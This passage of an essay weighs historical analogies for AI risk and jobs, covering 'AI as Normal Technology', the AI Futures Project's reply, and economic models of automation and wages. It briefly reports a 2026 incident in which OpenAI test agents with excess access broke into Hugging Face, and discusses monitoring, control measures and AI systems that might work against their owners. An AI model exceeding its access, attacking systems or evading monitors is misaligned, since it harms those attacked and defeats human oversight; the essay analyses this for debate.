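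Critics often use a story by the philosopher John Leslie in which fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. If he can learn something from being alive, it seems humanity can too. Others deny that he can conclude this from his survival alone, and philosophers have not settled the question.

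This dispute matters less to the stock response than one might expect. If the critics are right, the full record counts as evidence, and we return to Laplace's rule and the problem of choosing a reference class. If they are wrong, we can learn little about extinction from the record and have to study accidents and near misses that people survived. Either way, a list of harmless inventions is a poor substitute for examining how AI systems behave and how people manage them.

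### "AI as Normal Technology"

The strongest case for expecting AI to resemble earlier technologies is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will probably change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They acknowledge that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and they expect AI to cause similar harms. They also do not rely on the record of past technologies to predict that AI will turn out well, and they deny that there is any useful reference class for AI risk.

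Some people who make this argument use history to find out what slows a technology down and what makes it safer. They separate three stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. A breakthrough can speed up the first stage overnight, but the other two have their own limits. Factories had electric motors for decades before becoming much more productive, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt the factories around electric power.

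The delay is longer where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is useful because newer tools can fail in practice. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

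Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to loss of control by distinguishing capability from power. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they say it becomes dangerous only if people also give it power over things that matter. People who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that a capable enough system will get that power, so they try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from getting the power. Their methods come largely from older fields of engineering: audits, monitoring, devices that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and the computer security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs for its task.

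They also think that the normal way of adopting technology weeds out badly behaved systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole to do it, people would soon switch it off and redesign it, so it would never be able to turn the world into paperclips.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that companies often compete by neglecting safety, as they did with steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. They say this stopped when regulation made the companies bear the costs of accidents. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But they admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow. They also leave military AI out of their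 analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, argues in a reply co-written by Scott Alexander that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most careful users, but the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals may hesitate for years over an official sepsis tool while their doctors type questions into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures are for the number of users, so they don't quite answer the original point about how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

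The reply is more convincing for AI companies, where fast adoption would matter most. They can use their newest models immediately, with few regulations and no shortage of skill, and the AI Futures Project expects them to use AI to build better AI. If that works, slow adoption in hospitals and factories will not delay the arrival of very capable systems.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. But the incident also supports the remedies in their essay, because ordinary safety practice might well have worked if OpenAI had applied it. The agents had far more access to one another and to the internet than their task required, and OpenAI believes that monitoring of a kind it introduced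 later would have caught them before the break-in.

In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified how much of their argument depends on slow adoption. Slow adoption supports their view that AI will change the labour market gradually. But an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change their habits, so their view of deliberate misuse depends on whether defenders can keep ahead of attackers. They want governments to strengthen society's defences, and they warn that trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation would be costly and that some would get out anyway. A system that escaped its developers would not have to wait for organisations either, so their case on loss of control must also rest on those defences and on the engineering methods.

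The two sides disagree about whether such methods would work against a very capable opponent. The AI Futures Project agrees that they are valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because they gain time. It compares later systems to a foreign intelligence service. A firm that fears ordinary criminals can rely on good passwords and spam filters, but an agency that fears foreign spies also has to ask whether its own staff are loyal. If some of the AI systems guarding a network might be working against their owners, the systems' goals matter again. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection, arguing that AI also helps people detect deception and that defenders can look inside the system they are checking. Finding out whether that advantage lasts will take experiments, since the history of earlier technologies can't settle it.

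Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The AI Futures Project fears that policymakers will hear this as permission to ignore the risk. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description of the Covid debate in early March 2020. One group extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other, whom Cowen called "base-raters", observed that the world rarely changes quickly and thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The base-raters, who used the same induction as people who list past panics, turned out to be wrong within weeks. One example can't show that such people are usually wrong, as Alexander's own post on coffee shows, and the AI Futures Project accepts that other alarms came to nothing.

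Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 as their example of a speculative risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Laplace's rule gives about the same chance that the next technology will be unsafe after fifty safe ones. The astronomers kept measuring the asteroid's orbit until they could rule out a collision, rather than dismissing the risk because earlier scares had come to nothing.

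## "New jobs have always replaced the old ones"

The record of earlier technologies is better evidence about jobs than about catastrophe. Machines have taken over human work many times, and economists could study the effects because humanity survived each time. Most people in Britain and America once lived by farming. Very few do now, yet most adults who want a job have one.

People who apply this record to AI usually reason as follows:

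1. Machines have been replacing human labour for over two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment.
2. The reason is that new work for people appeared as the old work went.
3. New work for people will appear in the same way as AI takes over today's work.
4. So AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment.

Dossier accepts that AI may take some jobs but argues that technology only "reshuffles" the labour market. Its example is the sewing machine, which people expected to ruin seamstresses but which led to a garment industry that employed far more of them. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos expects AI to create a labour shortage, with new jobs in new areas. The site objects that nobody knows what those areas are. This objection is weak because nobody in 1940 could have predicted the job of cybersecurity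 analyst.

The first premise is broadly true. Mass unemployment has occurred, notably in the 1930s, but it ended each time, and economists mostly blame it on collapses in spending. The other two premises need closer examination.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists often accuse people who worry about automation of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people to do. But when a machine makes clothes cheaper, a family can buy more clothes or spend the savings in a restaurant, and somebody has to make the clothes or cook the meal.

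Someone who says that 30 per cent of workers will be idle because AI can do 30 per cent of today's tasks commits the fallacy of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. Several other worries do not depend on that assumption. A translator can expect demand for human translators to fall without assuming anything about the total amount of work. A person can also accept that new jobs will appear but fear that they will come too late or pay too little. And someone who thinks AI will do both the old work and the new may believe that the amount of work has no limit.

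The opposite mistake is to infer that because the total amount of work can grow, the amount for people must grow too. Whether it does depends on whether people or machines are better at the additional work.

### Three effects of a new machine

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer a way to think about this. They treat production as a collection of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. New technology then affects the demand for labour in three ways:

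- **Displacement:** machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers the share of income that goes to workers.
- **Productivity:** goods become cheaper and output grows, which raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do.
- **Reinstatement:** new tasks appear in which people have the edge over machines, which raises workers' share again.

In a simple version of the model, customers spend the same amount on every task, so workers' total pay equals their share of the tasks multiplied by output. Suppose output is 100 and people do 60 per cent of the tasks. AI then takes on a sixth of their work, or 10 per cent of all tasks.

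| Situation | Share of tasks that people do | Output | Workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| AI takes over 10% of tasks and saves little | 50% | 105 | 52.5 |
| AI takes over 10% of tasks and saves a lot | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| AI saves little, but new tasks for people restore their share | 60% | 105 | 63 |

If total pay falls, wages or the number of jobs must fall too. A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one, because it replaces them in the same tasks but makes the economy hardly any richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. An example would be an automatic telephone menu that replaces a receptionist but saves the firm little more than it costs.

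The productivity effect can make up for a moderate loss of tasks but is less likely to offset a large one. To keep total pay at 60, output would have to double if people's share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, and grow sixfold if it fell to 10. The optimistic argument therefore depends heavily on new tasks.

The model doesn't guarantee that new tasks for workers will appear fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment in the United States had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because automation was displacing workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks were being created for them and productivity was growing more slowly. The second premise is therefore right that new work has offset the loss of old work, but this offset had begun to weaken before ChatGPT existed.

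### Counting new kinds of work

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much new work appeared in the United States between 1940 and 2018. The researchers used the Census Bureau's index for sorting the job titles people write on their forms. Clerks report titles that keep coming up but fit nothing in the index, and managers add the jobs they judge distinct and common enough. The researchers compared each decade's edition with the one before and discarded titles that were only rewordings of old ones.

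The new titles include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and sommelier in 2010. A job may exist long before its title is added to the index. Orville and Wilbur Wright each listed their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, four decades before the index included airplane designer.

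Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that entered the index after 1940, including 74 per cent of professionals and 46 per cent of production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau does not record how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held them. When they checked this method against the full records for 1940, occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more people in new jobs, but the increase was less than proportional.

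Many of the jobs are also less new than their titles suggest. People gave manicures long before "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000, and a solar electrician is an electrician with some extra training. But even a true figure well below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that the amount of work for people is not fixed.

The study gives less support to the view that automation itself creates the replacement jobs. It compared the text of American patents with descriptions of each occupation. A patent counted as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, as one for automatic mail-processing equipment did. A patent counted as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, as one for a method of strengthening fingernails did, meaning that it could make the workers' output better or more varied. New job titles tended to appear where there was a lot of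 augmentation, but automation did not predict them.

Demand also affected how quickly new job titles appeared. Competition from Chinese imports slowed their arrival in the occupations it hit, while changes in the age of the population sped it up in others. So a machine that takes over a job does not automatically create another. The replacement has to come from elsewhere in the economy, and the people who need it may live too far away or lack the right training.

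The kind of new work has also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For people who did not go to college, low-paid personal and health services have replaced most of the new middle-wage work. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while the effect of augmentation has not grown to match, though they say their measures are too rough to settle this.

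The study covers 1940 to 2018, and almost nobody who was working in 1940 was still working in 2018, so it cannot show what happened to the individuals who lost their jobs. To learn that, we have to look at particular cases.

### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels described his own time quite well. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares how fast output per worker and real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) grew in Britain.

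| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions were coming into use. Allen argues that this was because the new technology increased the demand for capital, such as machines and factories. The rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20, and the share of national income that went to profits more than doubled. Owners saved and invested much of this money. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to meet the new demand, and wages began to rise along with output. On his account, the workers' low share of income helped pay for factories that benefited their grandchildren.

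Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He calculates that output per worker rose by 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840, even on the estimates Allen used. With newer data, he finds that it rose by only 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, while real wages rose by about 12 per cent. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850.

Crafts also argues that Allen adjusted wages for the wrong prices when calculating labour's share of national income. The prices of what workers buy matter for their standard of living, but labour's share depends on the prices of what they make. British factories made cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper relative to what workers bought. When Crafts adjusts wages for the prices of what Britain produced, labour's share hardly changes, and the growth in profits comes at the expense of landowners.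 He concludes that anyone looking for a past technology that badly reduced labour's share "must look elsewhere".

If Crafts is right, machine owners did not take the workers' share. He still accepts that living standards improved very slowly for half a century. Two more optimistic estimates by other historians put real wage growth between 1780 and 1840 at 35 and 46.5 per cent, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data behind them. He adds that the population was growing about three times as fast as before, which in earlier centuries would have cut wages by about a quarter. Workers might therefore have become poorer without the new machines.

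These are averages, and the losses were concentrated in particular trades. A hand weaver who was 20 in 1800 was 60 before wages in general began their long rise, and by then the power loom had destroyed his trade. His grandchildren may well have had better jobs than he did. This happened without lasting mass unemployment, so the first premise can be true even when a whole generation of workers gains little or loses badly.

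Britain's Industrial Revolution is an uncertain guide to the speed of AI's effects. Crafts finds that output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4 per cent a year in the sixty years after 1770. If AI changed the economy quickly, people might get richer much sooner, but they would also have much less time to change trades.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

In 2011 President Barack Obama cited cash machines as an example of technology that lets businesses operate with fewer workers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) answered with data from the economist James Bessen. As banks installed the machines, the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly.

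The usual explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. ATM Marketplace reports that between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent. This productivity effect was not quite large enough to offset the fall in tellers per branch. The figures by themselves imply that the number of urban tellers fell by 7 per cent (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), so something else must have helped to keep up the national total.

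The teller's job may have changed. Once machines were handing out the cash, banks could use tellers to sell products and build relationships with customers. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, mentions some evidence that banks began to hire more tellers with degrees and to pay them more. The number of tellers also held steady while total employment in the United States grew by about 40 per cent between 1980 and 2010, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

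Many people tell only the first part of the story of bank tellers. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* says that customers can now pay in cheques by phone but that tellers and branches had remained, and supports this with branch numbers up to 2017. Dossier likewise says that teller numbers rose for decades and does not mention what came next.

Teller employment then went into a long decline. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that it has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010 and that job advertisements have fallen by almost two-thirds. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, there were 339,200 tellers in 2025, and the bureau expects 44,700 of those jobs to disappear by 2035.

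Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, gives a better version of the argument because he covers both cash machines and mobile banking. He says cash machines automated one task, but mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank. The share of customers who mainly used a branch fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. The change also needed a 2000 law that made electronic signatures as valid as ink ones. Branch closures then rose sharply, especially at large banks, which the Richmond Fed's *Branch Banking* describes as better at serving customers online.

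A mid-career bank teller in the 1980s had little to fear, and someone who started then could have retired before the number of jobs had fallen far. The later losses probably hurt people who never became tellers most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave, so banks can shrink the occupation partly by not filling some of them. That is kinder than mass dismissal, but it closes a route into office work for people with only a high-school diploma.

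New jobs did appear in banking. Schickling lists loan officers and fraud specialists from the years when branches were spreading, and cybersecurity analysts and payment engineers from the years of mobile banking. But moving from the old jobs to the new ones can be hard. Loan officers usually need a bachelor's degree, though their median pay is $76,690 a year, compared with $43,030 for tellers. Some tellers make the move, but many would first need years of study.

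Schickling thinks AI is still in its cash-machine phase, because language models automate some tasks and help with many more. He expects serious disruption only when firms reorganise their work around AI, and he concludes that fears of widespread job loss are probably overblown. His history is a good reason to expect a delay, but not to expect a mild second phase. Banking also needed about thirty years and a separate invention, the smartphone, to get from the first phase to the second. With AI, a few rounds of improvement could turn the tool that helps a clerk today into one that does the clerk's whole job.

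### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the 1980s that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. At first, machines increased the demand for horses. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still had to carry passengers and goods to the station, and the number of horses in the United States grew several times over during the nineteenth century. In 1900 it was still true that new work for horses had always replaced the old, but machines later took over that work too.

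Then engines became small enough for cars, lorries and tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules at the end of the First World War and about 3 million by 1960. The new vehicles created a lot of work, such as driving, repairs and road building, but horses could do hardly any of it. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

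Replacing horses with machines hurt the horses and the people whose trades depended on them, such as harness makers and breeders. The change took around forty years, longer than a horse lives, so much of it happened because owners bred fewer animals.

People differ from horses in important ways. They can own shares in the machines that replace them and vote for a government that taxes those machines, which is reason to expect that people without jobs could still have an income. That eases the worry about poverty, but it doesn't show that people would still have jobs. People also want the company and attention of other people, which gives them a source of work that horses never had. Most importantly, people can learn new occupations, as a farm labourer's daughter could when she became a typist.

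There was new work for horses as long as machines still depended on them, and it disappeared once machines no longer did. This doesn't mean that people will become unemployable, but it does show that no law of economics guarantees new work for whoever did the old work.

### What if AI learns the new tasks too?

In the cases that turned out well, people moved into work that machines could not do. A combine harvester could replace a field of labourers, but it could not do the filing in the offices where their children found jobs. Engineers had to design a new machine for each new task, which often took decades. The third premise holds only if people can still move into new work well before AI can do it.

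The evidence on job titles can't test that assumption, because the census index lists only work that people do. A new task that went straight to a machine would never appear in it. Autor and colleagues say it is quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but that they could not measure them. Bezos's forecast of jobs that nobody can yet name is reasonable, but without knowing what those jobs are, nobody can know that AI will be unable to do them.

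The task model shows roughly how much depends on the head start, the number of years people do a new task before AI takes it over. Suppose that each year new tasks worth 1 per cent of all spending replace an equal amount of old ones. Once the economy settles, people do only the tasks still within their head start, so their share of all tasks is the yearly rate of new tasks multiplied by the head start, up to 100 per cent.

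| Years before AI can do a new task | People's share if 1% of tasks are new each year | People's share if 3% are new each year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 5% | 15% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The numbers are illustrative, and tasks that AI never learns would add to people's share. But they show that a faster flow of new tasks helps only if people can keep doing them for a while. If AI tripled the flow and cut the head start from 60 years to 5, people's share would still drop from 60 to 15 per cent. Total pay would then fall unless output grew at least fourfold.

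If people had only a short head start on AI in each new job, the change would be hard on workers even if total pay held up. Someone who had to change occupations every five years would need eight over a forty-year career. A person may take years to qualify for each one, whereas a company that has trained an AI system to do a task can copy the system across the economy almost at once.

There are good reasons to think that people will keep their head start on new tasks. One is that AI systems learn from examples, and a truly new task has few, so people may have to do it first. Another is that customers may go on wanting a person for some work whatever machines can do. Many titles in the census index, such as tattooer, hypnotherapist, conference planner and drama therapist, arose more from changing tastes and incomes than from technology. Demand for such services would protect some employment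 indefinitely, though growth in personal services has so far meant mostly low-paid jobs for people without degrees.

Optimists also point out that firms are slow to adopt new technology. Schickling makes this argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor make it at greater length. It is a good reason to expect today's jobs to last longer than AI's abilities alone would suggest. It is a weaker reason to expect new jobs for people, because much of the delay comes from existing staff, habits and equipment. A new task has none of these, so a firm setting up a new department can give the work to AI from the start.

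Physical limits might protect people for longer. Robots are still clumsy, and chips and electricity are scarce, so companies will use AI first where it earns the most and leave other work to people. But in Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, the new technology needed more capital than Britain had, which made capital very profitable, and wages didn't rise until investment caught up. A shortage of chips could similarly preserve jobs while most of the gains went to the chips' owners.

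The past two centuries justify some confidence that an economy can find new work for people as long as machines are slow to learn it. This is much less reassuring to a 45-year-old payroll clerk, who needs to know whether the new work will arrive within a few years, what it will pay, and whether anyone will hire her.

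## "There will always be work for people, and my job is safe"

Some people would cite comparative advantage to tell that clerk not to worry, even if AI learns every new task as soon as it appears. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day beat people at every conceivable task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like those of 2024. IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* quotes this passage and calls the argument convincing.

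When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers thought he had promised good jobs no matter how capable AI becomes. He had said only that such jobs are possible, and that they depend on a limit on the amount of AI that does not also limit people.

### One example, worked twice

A producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better than others, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other things to do it. Smith borrows an example from economics textbooks, in which a venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

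Suppose that in an hour a person can write 2 reports or make 1 care visit to somebody who is frail, while an AI system with a robot body can write 100 reports or make 10 visits. The AI is better at both. But in the time each takes to make one visit, the AI could write 10 reports and the person only 2, so the person has the comparative advantage in visits. If ten people each spend an hour taking over a visit from the AI instead of writing reports, they write 20 fewer reports and the AI writes 100 more, while the number of visits stays the same.

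The person's earnings depend on how scarce AI is. Suppose AI hours are limited and customers will buy any number of reports at $10 each. An hour of AI then brings in $1,000 from reports, so its owner will switch it to visits only if they sell for more than $100 each. The person can therefore charge up to $100 for a visit, if customers will pay that much, and can otherwise earn $20 an hour writing reports.

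Now suppose anyone can buy as many AI hours as they like for $1 each. Ten visits then cost $1, so nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents for a visit.

| | AI hours are scarce | AI hours are unlimited at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an AI hour | $1,000 | $1 |
| Price of a report | $10 | $0.01 |
| Highest price of a visit | $100 | $0.10 |
| Person's hourly pay for writing reports | $20 | $0.02 |
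| Person's hourly pay for making visits | Up to $100 | $0.10 |

The person still does better by making visits in the second case, so they still have a comparative advantage, but nobody could live on the pay. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection more generally, arguing that comparative advantage implies that some human labour stays valuable, but implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

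Comparing the two cases in dollars is slightly misleading, though, because prices differ as well as pay. At the top rate, an hour of visits buys ten reports in either case. The difference is in what else the person can buy. If a loaf of bread costs $3, $100 buys 33 loaves and 10 cents buys a thirtieth of one. If cheap AI also made bread, rent and electricity a thousand times cheaper, the person would be as well off as before. That is easier to imagine for things whose cost is mostly labour than for things that need a lot of land or energy.

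### How scarce will AI be?

Readers often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap computing will become. He answers that no amount of abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and the extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses, so it remains wasteful to put AI to its worst uses.

He is right that as long as the supply of AI is finite, using it for one thing means giving up another. But the price of an AI hour depends on the least valuable use that is still worth paying for, not on the most valuable one. If companies can supply another hour for $1, they will keep adding hours until the last one is worth about $1. The argument therefore works only if something stops them from adding more.

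Smith's candidate is the difficulty of making chips. He cites Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He is less confident about energy, because people need it too. If owners of AI could turn energy into ever more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. He thinks governments would step in before that happened. In 2026 he wrote that readers could read the essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy that people need to live.

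Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, if they used the most advanced models. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, so these agents would supply as many working hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so on these figures the best AI will still be scarce at the end of 2027, and its owners will have to choose what to use it for.

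But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models. Epoch AI also finds that since 2023 the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $1,000 today would cost less than 50 cents in three years. People whose work an older model can do may therefore be in the second column of the table while the newest models are still expensive.

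### What Restrepo's model implies

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, models the long-run effects of AGI. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computers, given enough computing power, or "compute". He assumes that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which might include producing energy and advancing science, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or, he suggests, academic economics, can stay at the same level without holding back growth. In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

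Wages do not fall to zero, because a worker saves compute that the economy could use elsewhere. But nobody earns more than the value of the compute needed to replace them. In the example above, a visit takes a tenth of an AI hour, so the person's pay for the visit can't exceed a tenth of the price of an AI hour, whether that is $100 or 10 cents.

Fortune (2026) reported the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may never be automated", but he calls this an intriguing possibility. His explanation is also less comforting, because firms would leave this work to people only if so many were available that their wages were lower than the cost of the compute, and those wages would not rise as the economy grew.

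In the model, workers' share of income falls towards zero because compute keeps growing while the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If compute doubled every year, it would match human capacity in roughly 16 to 23 years, and from then on workers could earn at most half of all income. This is only a rough guide, since an AI system may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

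A small share of a vast economy could still be a good living. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI:

1. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before it existed.
2. They would produce what they used to produce, and so could earn their old wages.
3. If their total wages outside the zone were lower than that, the economy could produce more by moving them in.
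4. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so total wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones.

The argument is ingenious, but it covers only the total, and some workers could lose a great deal while others gained. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce things. If land and energy are scarce too, people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof then fails. He can still show that wages and income from land combined would rise, but that is little help to a worker who rents. He expects the damage to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

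Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured", partly because Restrepo starts from an economy with no computer automation. Today's workers already earn more because of the machines they use, so a promise that they will do no worse than people without computers may not be worth much to them. They also point out that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job. And if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, workers might not receive even what the market would have paid them.

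The transition matters as well as the final state, since most people alive now will spend their careers in it. In Restrepo's model, if compute limits automation, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by the methods available, each breakthrough spreads at once. Workers who lose their last protected task then take a sudden pay cut, because they had been earning extra for a skill that nothing else could supply.

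Thompson and colleagues think the whole process may be slow. They cite an estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do would remain cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The language model prices tracked by Epoch AI have been falling by nearly half every quarter. This doesn't refute the estimate, which is about computer vision, but language models may leave office workers much less time.

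### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published by Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) guesses that the chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to survive is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. The numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is standard economics.

He starts from a common formula for an economy's output, *Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ. *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, or *a* × *Y*/*L*. AI that can do everything a worker does counts as extra labour. The table uses illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

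| What happens | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour grows 1,000-fold | 6% |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold | 50% |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold, and technology doubles output | 100% |
| Labour, capital and land all grow 1,000-fold | 100% |

Barnett's short-term worry corresponds to the first row. Companies can copy AI workers as fast as they can make chips, but nobody can double a railway network that quickly, so a huge workforce might have to share much the same equipment. His long-term worry is about land and other things that nobody can make more of. Better technology can make up for this shortage only temporarily. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

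Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the survivors' labour became scarcer. AI removes this limit, because AI workers only have to earn enough to cover their running costs, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

The argument about the limits of technology may well be right, but it is almost irrelevant to 2045. The one-in-three figure must come mainly from the short-term worry, and Barnett says it reflects his hope that innovation will keep wages up in the near term. The last two rows of the table show that the fall in wages depends on something remaining scarce, and that modest technical progress can offset the fall when land matters as little as it does here.

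The economist Philip Trammell takes a more even-handed view in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People often ask why anyone would hire a person if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell answers that a kilowatt-hour that could do that much would be extremely valuable, so power companies could charge more for it. The person's wage therefore need not fall to today's price of electricity. This is a good objection to the second half of the worked example, where the $1 price of an AI hour is only an assumption.

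Trammell finds that full automation reliably lowers wages if AI is a near-perfect substitute for people and the economy is also running short of something it can't expand. He notes that natural resources currently receive only a small share of income, so the shortage looks weak for now. But he also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. If robots working alone become productive enough, investors will put their money into robots instead of the tools that people use, and people produce less without those tools, as a surgeon would without an operating theatre. In the comments, Barnett replied that these were almost exactly the conditions he had in mind, so they disagree more about how likely the conditions are than about the economics.

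Barnett stresses that people could live well on dividends, state benefits or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect most people to become vastly better off as their wages collapse. They published it on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Many people own no shares, so their prosperity would depend on a government that taxes AI and shares out the money.

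All of this assumes that people own the AI and that governments can make its owners pay. Smith worries that AI might one day demand to own itself, in which case its profits would no longer go to people. So anyone who expects to live on money from AI has a strong interest in whether people can control it, even though comparative advantage has nothing to do with that question.

### Work that customers want a person to do

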